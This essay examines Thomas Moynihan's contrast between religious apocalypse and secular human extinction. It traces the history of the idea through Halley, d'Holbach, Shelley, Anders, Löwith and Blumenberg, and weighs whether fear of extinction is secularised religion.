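# Thomas Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction

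## What does Moynihan mean by apocalypse and by extinction?

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas who studies how people have thought about the future of the human species. He wrote his Oxford doctorate on *The intellectual discovery of human extinction*, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists him as a research affiliate. Existential risk, or X-risk, means a risk of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. In *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), Moynihan argues that nobody could think clearly about such a risk until a few centuries ago. Urbanomic, the book's publisher, says existential risk is not a "secular reprise of religious prophecies of apocalypse".

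To defend that claim, Moynihan has to separate two ideas that people commonly call "the end of the world". He uses "apocalypse" to mean an end of the world that reveals and completes a moral order. The original Greek word means "revelation", and the "doom" in "doomsday" once meant judgement. On Judgement Day, God sorts the good from the bad and resolves whatever looked unjust in history. Moynihan uses "extinction" to mean the permanent loss of humanity and its values while the physical universe continues. In an article for The Conversation, he wrote that extinction "reveals precisely nothing" and called the two ideas "utterly different, even contradictory".

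It is right to call apocalypse and extinction "contradictory" if the word applies to a single event, because the last day of human history cannot both fulfil the moral order and leave it unfulfilled for ever. But a person can still fear each in turn, or confuse the two.

### The formula and where it comes from

In Moynihan's play on words, apocalypse secures "a sense of an ending", while extinction anticipates "the ending of sense". He explained this in a FUTURES Podcast interview, *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, describing apocalypse as the consummation of the moral order and extinction as its "irreversible frustration".

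The first half of the formula is the title of a book of literary criticism, Frank Kermode's *The Sense of an Ending* (1967). Kermode asked how stories help people make sense of time. He wrote that people are born and die in the middle of things and see neither the start nor the finish. To make sense of their lives, they need "fictive concords with origins and ends".

Kermode's smallest example is a clock. We agree that it goes tick-tock, although we invented the difference between the two sounds. Calling the second one "tock" makes it an end, which gives shape to the gap before it. Kermode cites experiments in which people who heard such a pattern could accurately reproduce the interval inside it, but could not spontaneously grasp the interval between one pattern and the next, even when it stayed constant. He calls tick "a humble genesis" and tock "a feeble apocalypse". The Bible has the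 same structure on the largest scale, opening with the Creation and closing with a vision of the end that is meant to sum up the whole. Kermode uses *kairos* for time that has meaning through its relation to an end, and *chronos* for mere succession. *Seer Blest*, an essay on Kermode in Open Letters Monthly, describes endings as "not terminations but completions", whereas extinction, as Moynihan describes it, ends things without completing them.

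The religious believer, however, thinks God supplies the order, while Kermode thinks people do, because they cannot live comfortably without it. Moynihan's formula draws on both views. The half about apocalypse depends on the believer's confidence that the universe itself will deliver justice. The half about extinction depends on something close to Kermode's view, because sense can end with human beings only if they were making it.

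Kermode also found the apocalyptic pattern in novels, in politics and in the nuclear anxiety of his own decade. C. B. Cox (1967), reviewing the book in *Kermode's purpose*, wondered whether Kermode had jumped too far from a desire for apocalypse to a general human need for beginnings, middles and ends. Moynihan doesn't have to settle that question, because he needs only the narrower point that a religious apocalypse gives meaning to the history before it.

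### One comet, three endings

Suppose that a comet strikes the Earth and kills every human being.

On one reading, God sent the comet. The dead rise, God judges them, and wrongs that went unpunished for centuries come to light. The comet is the last event in a history that always had a purpose, and the people it killed are present to learn what that purpose was.

On another reading, the comet ends one age among many. The Earth lies empty for a very long time, then life recovers and human beings appear again, build cities and eventually lose them too. According to Moynihan in The Conversation, the astronomer Edmond Halley similarly supposed that comets had destroyed earlier worlds and that civilisation had returned each time, and he thought only its return could morally justify the destruction.

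Extinction, for Moynihan, is an end without judgment. If a comet wiped out humanity, the just and the unjust would die alike, and no one would be left to read their books. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge imagined such a scene in an 1811 notebook, with the planet "scorched by a close comet and still rolling on".

The same comet impact could begin any of the three endings, and nobody on the ground could tell which. Extinction differs from judgement because there is no God who will put things right, and from the cycle because people do not come back. The second difference is more like a fact of natural history.

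Cyclical time has no obvious place in Moynihan's formula, because a cycle includes neither the final revelation of an apocalypse nor the final loss of extinction. Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that Greek thinkers tended to treat every change as the return of something old, whereas Christians saw history as moving forward along a preordained path. Kermode places apocalyptic thought among linear views of time and writes that apocalyptic history ends "not in a great New Year, but in a final Sabbath". He also warns that the line between linear and cyclical views is not sharp.

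A cycle does not need a moral purpose. People might return because whatever is possible happens again sooner or later, an assumption known as the principle of plenitude. The comet would then be as pointless as it is in the extinction story, but less final. Moynihan borrows biology's distinction between extirpation, the loss of a species from one place, and extinction, its permanent loss everywhere. In a cycle, the comet extirpates humanity, though from a period of time rather than a place.

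The cycle and the apocalypse both compensate for loss. In the cycle the lost thing comes back, and in the apocalypse a higher justice makes up for it. Moynihan's deepest contrast is therefore between these compensated losses and losses that nothing makes up for.

| | Apocalypse | Recurring cycle | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a moral order reach completion? | Yes | No, but what was lost returns | No, and it never will |
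| Does anyone remain to judge or remember? | God and the souls he judges | Later people, who may know nothing of the earlier ones | No human being |
| Does the physical world continue? | It ends or becomes something else | Yes, and people fill it again | Yes, without people |
| Is the loss permanent? | The old world goes for good; what mattered in it survives | No | Yes |
| Can human action change the result? | Not the final outcome, though perhaps one's own verdict | Not in the long run | Sometimes |

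The contrast in the last row is less sharp than Moynihan makes it. He says that God completes the moral order "regardless of us", and in The Conversation he concludes that under Judgement Day "nothing was ever truly at stake". That holds for the moral order as a whole, which cannot fail whatever anyone does. But for a believer who fears damnation, her own eternity is at stake, and she may think that her conduct helps to decide it. Extinction has exceptions too, since some cosmic disasters may be impossible for humans to prevent. Human action can often affect extinction risks, but that is a poor way to define them.

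A universe that continues after us is also less essential to extinction than it seems. Moynihan lists physics experiments that might destroy the universe among the dangers that Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute examined. Such an accident would leave no planet behind, but it still would not be an apocalypse, because it would involve no judgment or vindication. The empty Earth in Coleridge's note vividly illustrates the universe's indifference to us, but that indifference does not depend on the Earth surviving us. An apocalypse always differs from extinction because it completes a moral order, while extinction's permanence distinguishes it from the cycle.

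### The missing witness

Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that he could think of "barely any films" that properly represent human extinction, even though films depict the world's destruction every year. They show the collapse of a civilisation, a last survivor, or aliens and posthumans who arrive after us. In each case somebody is still there to understand what happened.

He makes the same point about ruins, a favourite subject of poets around 1800. A traveller brooding over a fallen city is evidence that history went on for someone, though perhaps not for the people who built the city. Extinction leaves no traveller, nor anyone else who could look back and regret. Moynihan asks how anyone could narrate the end of all narration, and concedes that a film that tried would be rather boring.

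Kermode noticed a related habit in apocalyptic thinking. He wrote that we project ourselves past the End, perhaps as "a small, humble elect", to see the whole structure, which we cannot see from the middle. In a religious apocalypse, that vantage point is part of the story, because the saved are still there afterwards. A disaster film puts its audience in the position of the elect, without the theology.

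This explains why extinction is hard to depict, but a story with a survivor can still be about extinction. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), an article adapted from the book, Moynihan himself credits Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) as the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe in which nonhuman ecosystems outlive humanity. A survivor narrates the novel because fiction needs a narrator, but the story is about the extinction, which will be complete when he dies.

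We can think about an unwitnessed world even though it is hard to picture. Geologists describe the Earth before there were animals to see it, without supposing that an observer was there. We can describe the world after us in the same way, because a description someone gives now doesn't require anyone to be present at the time it describes.

### From no humans to no meaning

The phrase "the ending of sense" means more than the absence of an audience. In The Conversation, Moynihan writes that extinction predicts "the end of meaning and morality itself", because "if there are no humans, there is nothing humanly meaningful left". The reason is much weaker than the conclusion, since it is close to a truism that nothing can matter to human beings when there are none. To conclude that meaning as such ends, Moynihan must also assume that meaning exists only where some being finds things meaningful,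 and that human beings are the only ones who do.

Moynihan traces the first premise to the Enlightenment. He told the FUTURES Podcast that between about 1650 and 1800 people came to see value as something they made through their dealings with one another, whereas earlier thinkers had believed it was built into the cosmos. If value "rests entirely on our own activity", it ends when that activity ends. But later in the same interview he says that other species, biodiversity and perhaps complexity itself have intrinsic value, regardless of how we respond to them. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a forest with intrinsic value would keep it after the last person died.

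Moynihan avoids this problem by distinguishing valuable things from beings that can recognise value. Humans are not the only valuable things in the universe, he says, but they are "the only evaluators that we currently know of". On this more careful reading of the formula, extinction would end judgement about what matters, so far as we know, but it would not follow that nothing mattered any more.

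A deer that the comet has burned but not killed illustrates the difficulty. Its pain is bad for it even if nobody is left to call it bad. Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, from moral patients, who can be harmed or helped. Human extinction might remove every moral agent on Earth but leave millions of moral patients, whose suffering would still matter morally.

Intelligent life elsewhere would also limit the loss, since sense would continue on another planet even if it ended on this one. Moynihan replies that we have no evidence of such life and should act as if we were alone. That is sensible advice under uncertainty, but it does not establish that human extinction would end all meaning, which depends on whether intelligent life exists elsewhere.

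It is harder to say what has to survive if humans have successors. In the FUTURES Podcast interview, Moynihan describes value as the ability to correct oneself, to see past wrongs and do better. That description isn't specific to any species, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without the ending of sense if some later kind of being inherited human knowledge and went on correcting it. It is less clear whether sense would have ended if the successors were clever but cared about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile, and the formula doesn't settle this.

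Extinction stops people from making human meaning, but it takes a further argument to show that it also cancels the meaning they have already made. On Kermode's account, an ending gives meaning to what came before it, so a story without a proper ending seems to lose something throughout. A friendship in ancient Athens does not obviously depend on an ending in this way. It mattered to the friends while it lasted, and a comet that wiped out humanity thousands of years later would not make it have mattered less.

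After the book came out, Moynihan said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had changed how he talks about extinction because the book had given humanity too much unique significance. He now described the loss as the frustration of a wider effort to make the world better, one that includes animals and other sentient beings as well as people. He also said the loss would be most severe if there were no other intelligent agents in our part of the cosmos. On this view, how much would be lost depends partly on other animals, aliens and any successors to humanity. The contrast with apocalypse survives this revision because it rested on there being nobody to make good the loss, rather than on humans being the only things of worth.

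## Which historical examples support the contrast?

Moynihan's contrast between compensated and uncompensated losses is also a claim about history. He holds that before the eighteenth century Western thinkers imagined many catastrophes but always expected the universe to make up for the damage. In his timeline, people took value to be indestructible until 1600. From 1600 to 1800 they knew that planets could perish, but assumed that other populated planets would replace them. From 1800 to 1950 they came to suspect that most of the universe was empty, and since about 1950 nuclear weapons have made extinction a matter of policy. The contrast with apocalypse depends mostly on the period before about 1830, when the old assumption gave way.

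### Why lost things had to come back

That assumption is the principle of plenitude. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan described three versions of it. The mildest holds that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger one adds that it will happen reliably and repeatedly, and the strongest holds that everything possible is happening right now and always will be.

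The mildest version doesn't imply that humanity would return, because it requires each possibility to come true only once, and humanity has already existed. Humanity's return would require the stronger version, which Moynihan connects with an old definition of possibility. He says ancient thinkers called something possible if it sometimes happens, whereas modern logicians require only that its description be coherent. The ancient thinkers took "sometimes" to include the future as well as the past, which leads to eternal return, the idea that whatever exists now will exist again, however long the gap.

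Moynihan reconstructs a tighter argument from Aristotle. The world has no beginning, so any species that could vanish for good would already have done so. But the world is full of species, so they cannot vanish for good. Anyone who wanted to escape this conclusion had to change the meaning of "possible" or give the world a beginning. Medieval theologians changed the meaning. The Persian al-Ghazali, around 1100, and Christian writers after him described possibility in terms of logical coherence. The Christians did so because Aristotle's view seemed to limit God's freedom to make a different world. Much later, geologists found that the Earth had a long history before complex life, so complex life did not have an infinite past, at least on this planet.

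Christians believed in a beginning and an end, so they could not rely on endless cycles. They relied instead on the belief that God had made the world as good as it could be and that a loss in one place was balanced by a gain elsewhere. Around 1800 the theologian William Paley still defended mice and mosquitoes by arguing that they filled places without people and so kept the world's value from falling too low. Moynihan originally called this outlook "indestructible value". The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the name describes only half of the view, since the total value could not rise either, and Moynihan now experiments with "invariable value".

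Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that "religiosity is not the key", because people could believe in plenitude without believing in God. He said atheism may be necessary for the modern idea of extinction but was not enough. His main example is the Roman poet Lucretius.

### Lucretius, Halley and Diderot

In a poem from the first century BC, Lucretius denied that gods run nature and predicted that our world would one day fall apart. Moynihan calls such passages "false friends" because they look modern until one reads further. But Lucretius also wrote that no visible object "ever suffers total destruction" and that other worlds hold "many different peoples".

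The quotation about other worlds is better evidence than the one about destruction. The line about destruction belongs to an argument that things break up into atoms and never into nothing. A species can still end if that is true, just as a house can be gone for good although its bricks survive. In his fifth book, Lucretius even writes that many kinds of animals died out because they lacked the strength, speed or cunning to survive. Moynihan describes these animals as monstrous creations that nature weeded out, but Lucretius discusses the monsters separately. On other worlds, Lucretius argues that nothing in the universe is the only one of its kind, so there must be other earths with other people on them. Humanity could then lose this world without coming to an end, and no god would have to save it.

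Moynihan misdates two of his examples in The Conversation. He dates a remark by Galileo about lifeless worlds to the 1660s and one by Edmond Halley about an inhabited inner Earth to 1753, but Galileo died in 1642 and Halley in 1742. Halley's *An Account of the Cause of the Change of the Variation*, in volume 16 of the *Philosophical Transactions*, put forward his hypothesis about the inside of the planet some sixty years before Moynihan's date. The errors do not damage the argument, since both men belong to the period before the break on either dating.

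Halley's writing on comets matters more. On 12 December 1694 he told the Royal Society that the shock of a comet might have caused Noah's Flood by driving the sea across the land and heaping up mountains. In *Some Considerations about the Cause of the Universal Deluge*, he wrote that the Earth looked as if it had risen "out of the Ruins of an old World". He gave up the link with the Flood a week later, after someone whose judgement he respected advised him that such a shock better suited a time before the Creation. *Some Farther Thoughts upon the Same Subject* places the shock "before the first Production of Man".

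He added that occasional catastrophes might be useful because they would bury soil that had hardened into stone and leave fresh earth on the surface. He admitted that it might seem hard "to destroy the whole Race" for the sake of its successors. But he reasoned that everyone dies soon anyway, and that a plague is terrible only to its survivors, since it makes no difference to the dying whether they are among 100,000 dead in a plague year or 25,000 in an ordinary one.

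Neither paper contains the words about returning civilisations that Moynihan quotes as Halley's, and a comet that struck before the first human being existed could not have ended an earlier civilisation. Halley fits the contrast insofar as he believed the loss would be compensated, since somebody would enjoy the better soil. But he is a poor example of belief in recurring civilisations. He also never asked what would be lost if the whole human race died without successors.

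The French philosopher Denis Diderot gives a clearer example of the belief that humans would return after extinction. According to Moynihan, when someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked Diderot whether humans would go extinct, he said yes, but that the "biped animal who carries the name man" would inevitably reappear after several million years. He was less confident in a dialogue he wrote in 1769, in which he imagines putting out the sun and relighting it. He expects new living things to follow, but does not dare to say whether they would include our plants and animals.

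### Doubts about return

Moynihan finds an earlier doubt in Claude-Nicolas Le Cat, a French polymath who published a history of the Earth in 1750. Le Cat described the usual cycles of ruin and renewal but left it unclear whether people would come back. When a shocked reviewer demanded an answer, Le Cat replied that our fossils would interest "the new inhabitants of the new world, if there be any". The joke in the last four words expresses uncertainty about humanity's return, but not a belief in permanent loss. The reviewer's shock is nearly as useful to Moynihan, because it suggests that educated readers took that return for granted.

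Baron d'Holbach, a friend of Diderot's, went further in the 1770s. He ridiculed the idea that beings like us live on other planets. He thought humans were a product of Earth's particular conditions and would disappear for good if the Earth perished. He and Lucretius were both materialists who thought our world could end, but Lucretius believed there were people on other worlds. No other pair of cases supports Moynihan's explanation so well, because unbelief alone had not produced the idea of permanent extinction, which appeared once an unbeliever also stopped believing in humans elsewhere.

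Fossils made it harder to believe that what had vanished would return. Early in the eighteenth century, the naturalist John Ray could suppose that unfamiliar shells belonged to animals still living deep in the sea. That explanation was harder to apply to mammoths, which were large land animals, though Thomas Jefferson still expected to find live ones in unexplored America into the 1790s. The French naturalist Georges Cuvier then compared fossil bones with those of living animals, and by 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

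Newspapers were discussing human extinction by 1816. Ash and sulphur from the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia had dimmed the sun and ruined harvests, and one article listed global cooling, rising oceans and a planetary fire among the ways humanity might end. It concluded, "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!" The joke works only if readers also know the kind of ending that prophets announce, so the article draws half of Moynihan's distinction, between a natural end and a revealed one, two centuries before he did. It is weaker evidence for the other half, because it lists ways to die with little about what would be lost, and Moynihan himself calls its tone glib.

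The old belief in eternal return coexisted with the idea of permanent extinction for well over a century. In 1796, the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the small chance of a comet striking the Earth would accumulate over long periods, yet he remained confident that civilisation would re-emerge. According to Moynihan, the belief that humanlike beings would inevitably evolve again was still common in 1918.

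### The two last men

One early novel about human extinction treats it as a step toward apocalypse, which suggests that writers had not completely separated the two ideas. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the "last man" genre to the French writer Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, who in 1805 imagined a future in which the population dwindles from a natural cause, infertility. But the Last Judgement cannot begin while the human race continues, so God sends Adam to persuade Omegarus, whose marriage could still produce children, to leave his wife. Omegarus obeys, and the dead begin to rise.

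In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills people with no plan or reason behind it, and nobody rises from the dead or receives justice. Moynihan points to the absence of "cosmic pomp and circumstance".

But Shelley kept more of the older pattern than his praise suggests. Her narrator, Lionel Verney, is still alive at the end, setting sail from Rome, so humanity is not quite extinct. He has wondered whether a couple might have survived somewhere and could repopulate the Earth, and the novel doesn't entirely rule this out. Extinction is also supposed to have no witnesses, but in the final sentence angels, the spirits of the dead and "the ever-open eye of the Supreme" watch his boat.

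Lord Byron's 1816 poem "Darkness" is bleaker. Its narrator recounts a dream in which the sun goes out, the last two survivors die of horror at the sight of each other, and the world is left "manless, lifeless". Moynihan prefers Shelley because ecosystems outlive humanity in her story, whereas in Byron's they die too. But extinction does not require a surviving biosphere, and Byron described a permanent, unredeemed loss ten years before Shelley.

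### Torres's rival history

The philosopher Émile P. Torres has also written a history of the idea of human extinction. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) follows the idea from the philosophers before Socrates to current work on existential risk. Torres's shorter Salon article, *We're all gonna die!*, starts with Xenophanes, born around 570 BC. Xenophanes knew of marine fossils on Malta and Paros and concluded that the Earth alternates between wet and dry ages. He thought that each wet age destroys every human being and each dry age brings humanity back. Empedocles and the Stoics held similar views.

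Torres calls this "weak" extinction, because it is temporary, and keeps "strong" extinction for the permanent kind. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) calls them "demographic" and "terminal" extinction. Moynihan calls the same ancient belief eternal return and does not count it as extinction. Much of the dispute over whether the idea of extinction is ancient is about this choice of words. Both historians think that nearly everyone in the West once considered humanity indestructible. They also agree that apocalypse is different from extinction. Torres writes that Christians expect "not termination but transformation".

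Torres gives the later date for the idea of permanent extinction. In Salon, Torres writes that it entered Western thought in the nineteenth century, as Christianity lost its hold on the educated and as physicists in the 1850s worked out the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Earth would eventually become too cold for life. D'Holbach had the idea about eighty years before the physics, which is awkward for this account. Torres's dates better fit when permanent extinction became widely credible than when someone first conceived of it.

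Torres and Moynihan disagree more deeply about causes. Torres argues that from the fourth or fifth century Christianity made even temporary extinction virtually unthinkable. On this view, if every person has an immortal soul, humanity as a whole must be immortal too, and God needs human beings to balance the scales of justice at the end. Moynihan gives the larger role to plenitude.

The evidence from antiquity supports Moynihan. Neither historian cites a Greek writer from the centuries before Christianity who believed that humanity would vanish for ever, so Christianity cannot have been the original obstacle to that idea. But plenitude does not explain why even temporary extinction became unthinkable, and Halley's papers give Torres some support. Halley imagined the destruction of "the whole Race" in 1694, but the papers appeared only in 1724, with a note explaining that he had held them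 back for fear of "the Censure of the Sacred Order".

Christianity had mixed effects, since its theologians helped to develop the idea of logical possibility that eventually weakened plenitude. The most likely history combines the two explanations. Beard and Torres come close to such a history when they call human extinction "a recent invention" and give four reasons why the idea came so late: the belief before Cuvier that species did not go extinct, the belief before Darwin that humans were separate from nature, religious teaching about the end, and the lack of an agreed natural cause that could kill everyone.

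### The Precambrian rabbit

Both histories depend on an absence of evidence, and most of what people thought in the past was never written down. Moynihan compares the problem to palaeontology. Because the fossil record has gaps, the oldest known fossil of a species is very unlikely to be the first animal of its kind, a bias called the Signor-Lipps effect. He accepts that he will probably never find the first statement of an idea. Le Cat's joke therefore gives only a latest date for the first doubts about return, which probably began earlier.

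Moynihan has also said what would shake his confidence. Asked what would make him doubt evolution, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane answered "a Precambrian rabbit", a fossil hundreds of millions of years too old. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that his equivalent would be an author from 300 BC who had anything as insightful or detailed to say about humanity's future as Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* is about existential risk. He admitted that he was setting the goalposts "very wide".

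Comparisons between Ord and ancient authors are too broad to test the contrast, because Ord had modern physics, biology and probability theory to draw on. No ancient author could have matched him, whatever that author believed about extinction. A better test would follow Haldane's suggestion that one skeleton in rock of the wrong age would refute evolution. The equivalent here would be one ancient or medieval passage whose author believed that all human beings will die, that none will ever live again here or elsewhere, and that no god or afterlife will make up for it. This test applies to Moynihan because he looks for ideas that were unthinkable, not merely unthought, before a certain time, and one clear exception would show that the idea was thinkable. The lack of an ancient author comparable to Ord supports only the much safer claim that people now understand the future better than they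 did.

An exception may be more likely outside the Western tradition, which Moynihan knows best. He concentrated on the West partly because he found much less scholarship in English on other traditions. Some Indian thought looks to him like plenitude, but he concedes that the Aztecs were different. They believed they lived under the fifth and final sun, and he has seen scholars claim that they expected no further universe after it, which would make its end a permanent loss with nothing to redeem it.

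He replies that the Aztecs thought the survival of the cosmos depended on their sacrifices, which put human beings at the centre of everything. He has yet to find an earlier tradition that combines every part of the modern idea: a significant loss of value, a physical universe that carries on aimlessly, and an end to humanity that may mean nothing. This is a fair description of how people think about extinction today, but it is too convenient as a historical test, because a tradition can have most of the parts and still not count. The Aztec universe would not have carried on, but life on Earth also ends in Byron's poem, and Moynihan accepts that Byron was writing about human extinction. In his timeline he states that the ancient mythologies "invariably" give the end of the world moral significance or a lesson. His evidence supports that claim for the Greek, Roman and Christian writers he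 has studied, but the Aztecs are a good reason not to extend it to everyone else.

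## Is the fear of extinction a religious apocalypse in secular form?

People who warn about human extinction are often told that preachers made similar warnings long ago. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), published in October, described "the end of the world is nigh" as one of humanity's oldest catch cries and added that dire predictions had accompanied "every so-called dangerous advance". Six weeks later, in the same newspaper, Jennifer O'Connell's *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* (2026) made the comparison more rudely. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compares the current warnings to a sermon of 1014, in which Archbishop Wulfstan of York told the English that "this world is in haste, and it is nearing the end".

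Jennifer O'Connell objects that people who warn about AI never name a project or company that someone could shut down. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, objects that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. Both objections could be right even if religion had no influence on the warnings.

The long record of failed predictions that the world would end is weaker evidence against a real danger than it looks. Anyone who knows of these failures lives in a world that has not ended, so every past prediction must have failed, whether the danger was small or large. The record does show that people predict the end too readily, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence from anyone who predicts it now.

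### False friends

When an interviewer asked Moynihan what relation religious ideas of apocalypse have to existential risk, he answered, "To be blunt, none." He calls the two ideas "false friends", a term he also applies to passages in Lucretius that only look modern. Linguists use the term for words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, and Moynihan's example is the German word *Gift*, which means poison. He says the fire and melodrama that apocalypse and extinction share are just "aesthetic accoutrements".

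His example supports a weaker claim than "none". The English *gift* and the German *Gift* both descend from an old Germanic word for something given. The German word came to mean a dose and then poison, though the older meaning survives in *Mitgift*, a dowry. Confusing the two words could be dangerous, but they are still related. Apocalypse and extinction could likewise differ completely in meaning and still share some history.

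Moynihan also told the FUTURES Podcast that prediction is "basically designed to notice when it's wrong", whereas prophecy doesn't account for its own uncertainty. He added that most prophecies describe what people want to happen, or want to happen to people they dislike.

Edmond Halley's forecast that a comet would return around the end of 1758 shows what Moynihan means. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut later calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet, and he predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. It did so in mid-March, and astronomers could use the one-month error to improve their methods.

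Religious believers have sometimes tested prophecies too. According to the Book of Deuteronomy, if a prophet's prediction does not come true, God did not send it. But that test only exposes a false prophet, whereas Clairaut's error helped the next astronomer do better. Moynihan is right about that difference, though it concerns how people hold a belief rather than what they believe. Someone could expect a godless extinction and refuse to consider any evidence against it.

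### Anders and the naked apocalypse

About half a century before Moynihan's book, the German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–92), a leading critic of nuclear weapons, distinguished an end that leads to God's kingdom from an end that leads to nothing. His essay is available in English as *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019). Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, find the German phrase, *Apokalypse ohne Reich*, in a collection that Anders published in 1972 and reissued under a new title in 1981.

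Anders calls an end with nothing after it a "naked apocalypse". He thought that hardly anyone had conceived of it before, except those who speculated that the universe would run down into a uniform cold. That overlooks d'Holbach and Byron, but Anders explains well why the idea is difficult. Believers in progress expected the kingdom without the apocalypse, because they thought the world was already improving and needed no catastrophe to save it. Communists kept both, with the revolution as the apocalypse and the classless society as the kingdom. Even the nihilists, who wanted to destroy God and conventional values, assumed that the world would still exist afterwards.

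Critics objected to Anders using a religious word for a situation that had nothing to do with religion. He replied that the theologians' apocalypse was the metaphor, since no real threat to the world had existed before 1945. The reply is clever, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Christians never used the word for destruction alone. Anders himself remarks that the apocalyptic end is "in a certain sense identical with the judgment". He has to add "naked" because the word "apocalypse" still implies the kingdom. Moynihan avoids the confusion by giving the two ideas separate names.

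Keeping the word, however, let Anders compare the nuclear age with the first Christian generations, who expected Christ to return very soon. In both periods, he writes, people live in a *Frist*, a period with a deadline. The world still exists, but only for the time being, and most people scoff at the warning. Those who believe it have to explain why the end has not come. Paul's generation decided that in some sense the end had already begun. Anders wants to prevent "not yet" from "being misunderstood as 'never'".

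The differences Anders lists are at least as striking as the similarities. The early Christians had good news to deliver, while the warning of nuclear war is only terrifying. They expected the end because people were guilty, whereas modern people would be guilty of causing it. The promised kingdom gave their history a direction, but a nuclear end would mean the whole past might as well never have happened. Paul had to console Christians who were disappointed that the end had not come, whereas Anders hoped it never would.

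Anders refuses to let "not yet" become "never". By Moynihan's test, this looks like prophecy, because no amount of survival could weaken the belief. Anders is right that a catastrophe can remain possible however long people avoid it, but he should let the years of survival change his estimate of its probability. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 per cent in every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been 0.9 to the power of 80, or about 1 in 4,600. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 45 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore almost rule out the higher risk but are only weak evidence against the lower one.

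### Löwith and Blumenberg

Anders's account of communism resembles an argument that the philosopher Karl Löwith had made at length in *Meaning in History* (1949). Löwith held that the ancient Greeks had no reason to ask where history as a whole was going, because they saw time as a cycle, whereas Jews and Christians did ask because they expected history to end in salvation. Modern believers in progress kept that expectation but stopped basing it on God. In Löwith's reading of Marx, the proletariat is a chosen people, the revolution is the last battle and communism is the kingdom of God without God. This is the secularisation thesis, which holds that a modern idea can be a religious idea with the same structure but without God.

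The idea of human extinction by itself fits Löwith's thesis poorly, because it includes no salvation. But people who write about existential risk often also describe the present as a decisive period, complain that few people heed the warning, and describe the immense future humanity could have if it survives. Moynihan himself describes the discovery of extinction as part of humanity's coming of age, and he titled the last chapter of *X-Risk* "Physical Salvation: Vocation". "Physical" marks the break with religion, since people would be saving themselves in this world, but "salvation" and "vocation" both have long religious histories.

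Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, finds the promised future in the technology industry. When Elon Musk predicted that money would not matter in 2036, Kahn read this as a vision of the lion lying down with the lamb rather than as economics. He may be right about its appeal. But anyone can check in 2036 whether money still matters, so a promise that resembles a religious one can also be a testable forecast.

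The philosopher Hans Blumenberg answered Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that Christians expect an event to break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect the future to grow out of what people are already doing. He traced the idea of progress to sources outside Christianity, such as astronomers who built on one another's observations over generations and early modern writers who decided they could surpass the ancients. He also argued that anyone who calls an idea secularised must show that religious content passed into it, not just that it resembles a religious idea.

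Blumenberg accepted that something of Christianity had survived, but he thought it was a question rather than an answer. Christianity had taught people to expect an account of history as a whole, and when they stopped believing the Christian account, they felt obliged to supply another. He called this "reoccupation", because a new answer takes the position an old one left empty.

Blumenberg's argument favours Moynihan on the history of the idea of extinction. Naturalists reached the idea through fossil bones, and d'Holbach reached it by doubting that beings like us lived on other planets, not by removing God from the Book of Revelation. Even a comet, which comes from outside the Earth, belongs to the same natural order as everything it hits. Reoccupation also explains what Moynihan's "none" leaves out. People who no longer expect a last judgement can still want to know what human history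 is for, and "Physical Salvation: Vocation" sounds like an answer.

Bousquet (2024) argues in *Nuclear existentialism* that some nuclear philosophers gave history a purpose again by treating the bomb as a trial through which frightened people would reach a higher freedom. That describes Karl Jaspers well, since he thought only a moral transformation could prevent extinction and hoped fear would help produce one. It describes Anders less well. He told his readers to "Frighten thy neighbour as thyself", but he promised them no kingdom if they obeyed, only the hope that they could "make the end times endless".

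A shared structure is also weaker evidence than critics suppose, because ordinary warnings have the same structure. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam will fail when the snow melts. Her warning includes a deadline, most of the town ignores her, and those who listen can hope for safety. Nobody would call her a prophet for this. Her warning would become apocalyptic in Moynihan's sense if she said the flood would drown only the wicked. Talk of existential risk has more in common with religion than her warning does, because it covers all of history and sometimes includes promises of far more than safety. Even so, a religious ancestry would not make the danger unreal, just as chemistry's roots in alchemy do not make chemists wrong about acids.

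### Damnation and Nineveh

Moynihan draws a practical lesson from his contrast: "Apocalypse coddles us with certainty, but extinction calls us to action." The fear of damnation is an obvious difficulty for him, though his remarks about hell on the FUTURES Podcast suggest a reply. In the medieval picture, he says, hell might be full of bad things, but it was still full, and the suffering there belonged to the moral order. A damned soul therefore does not mean that order has failed. This is little comfort to a believer who expects to go to hell. She may think she has more to lose than an unbeliever who expects only to be killed by a comet.

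Anders adds that Christians could come to see their fate as settled well before the last day. If the sacraments already decide between resurrection and condemnation, he writes, the final judgement becomes superfluous. Their fate was then at stake in ordinary life, where they could still do something about it.

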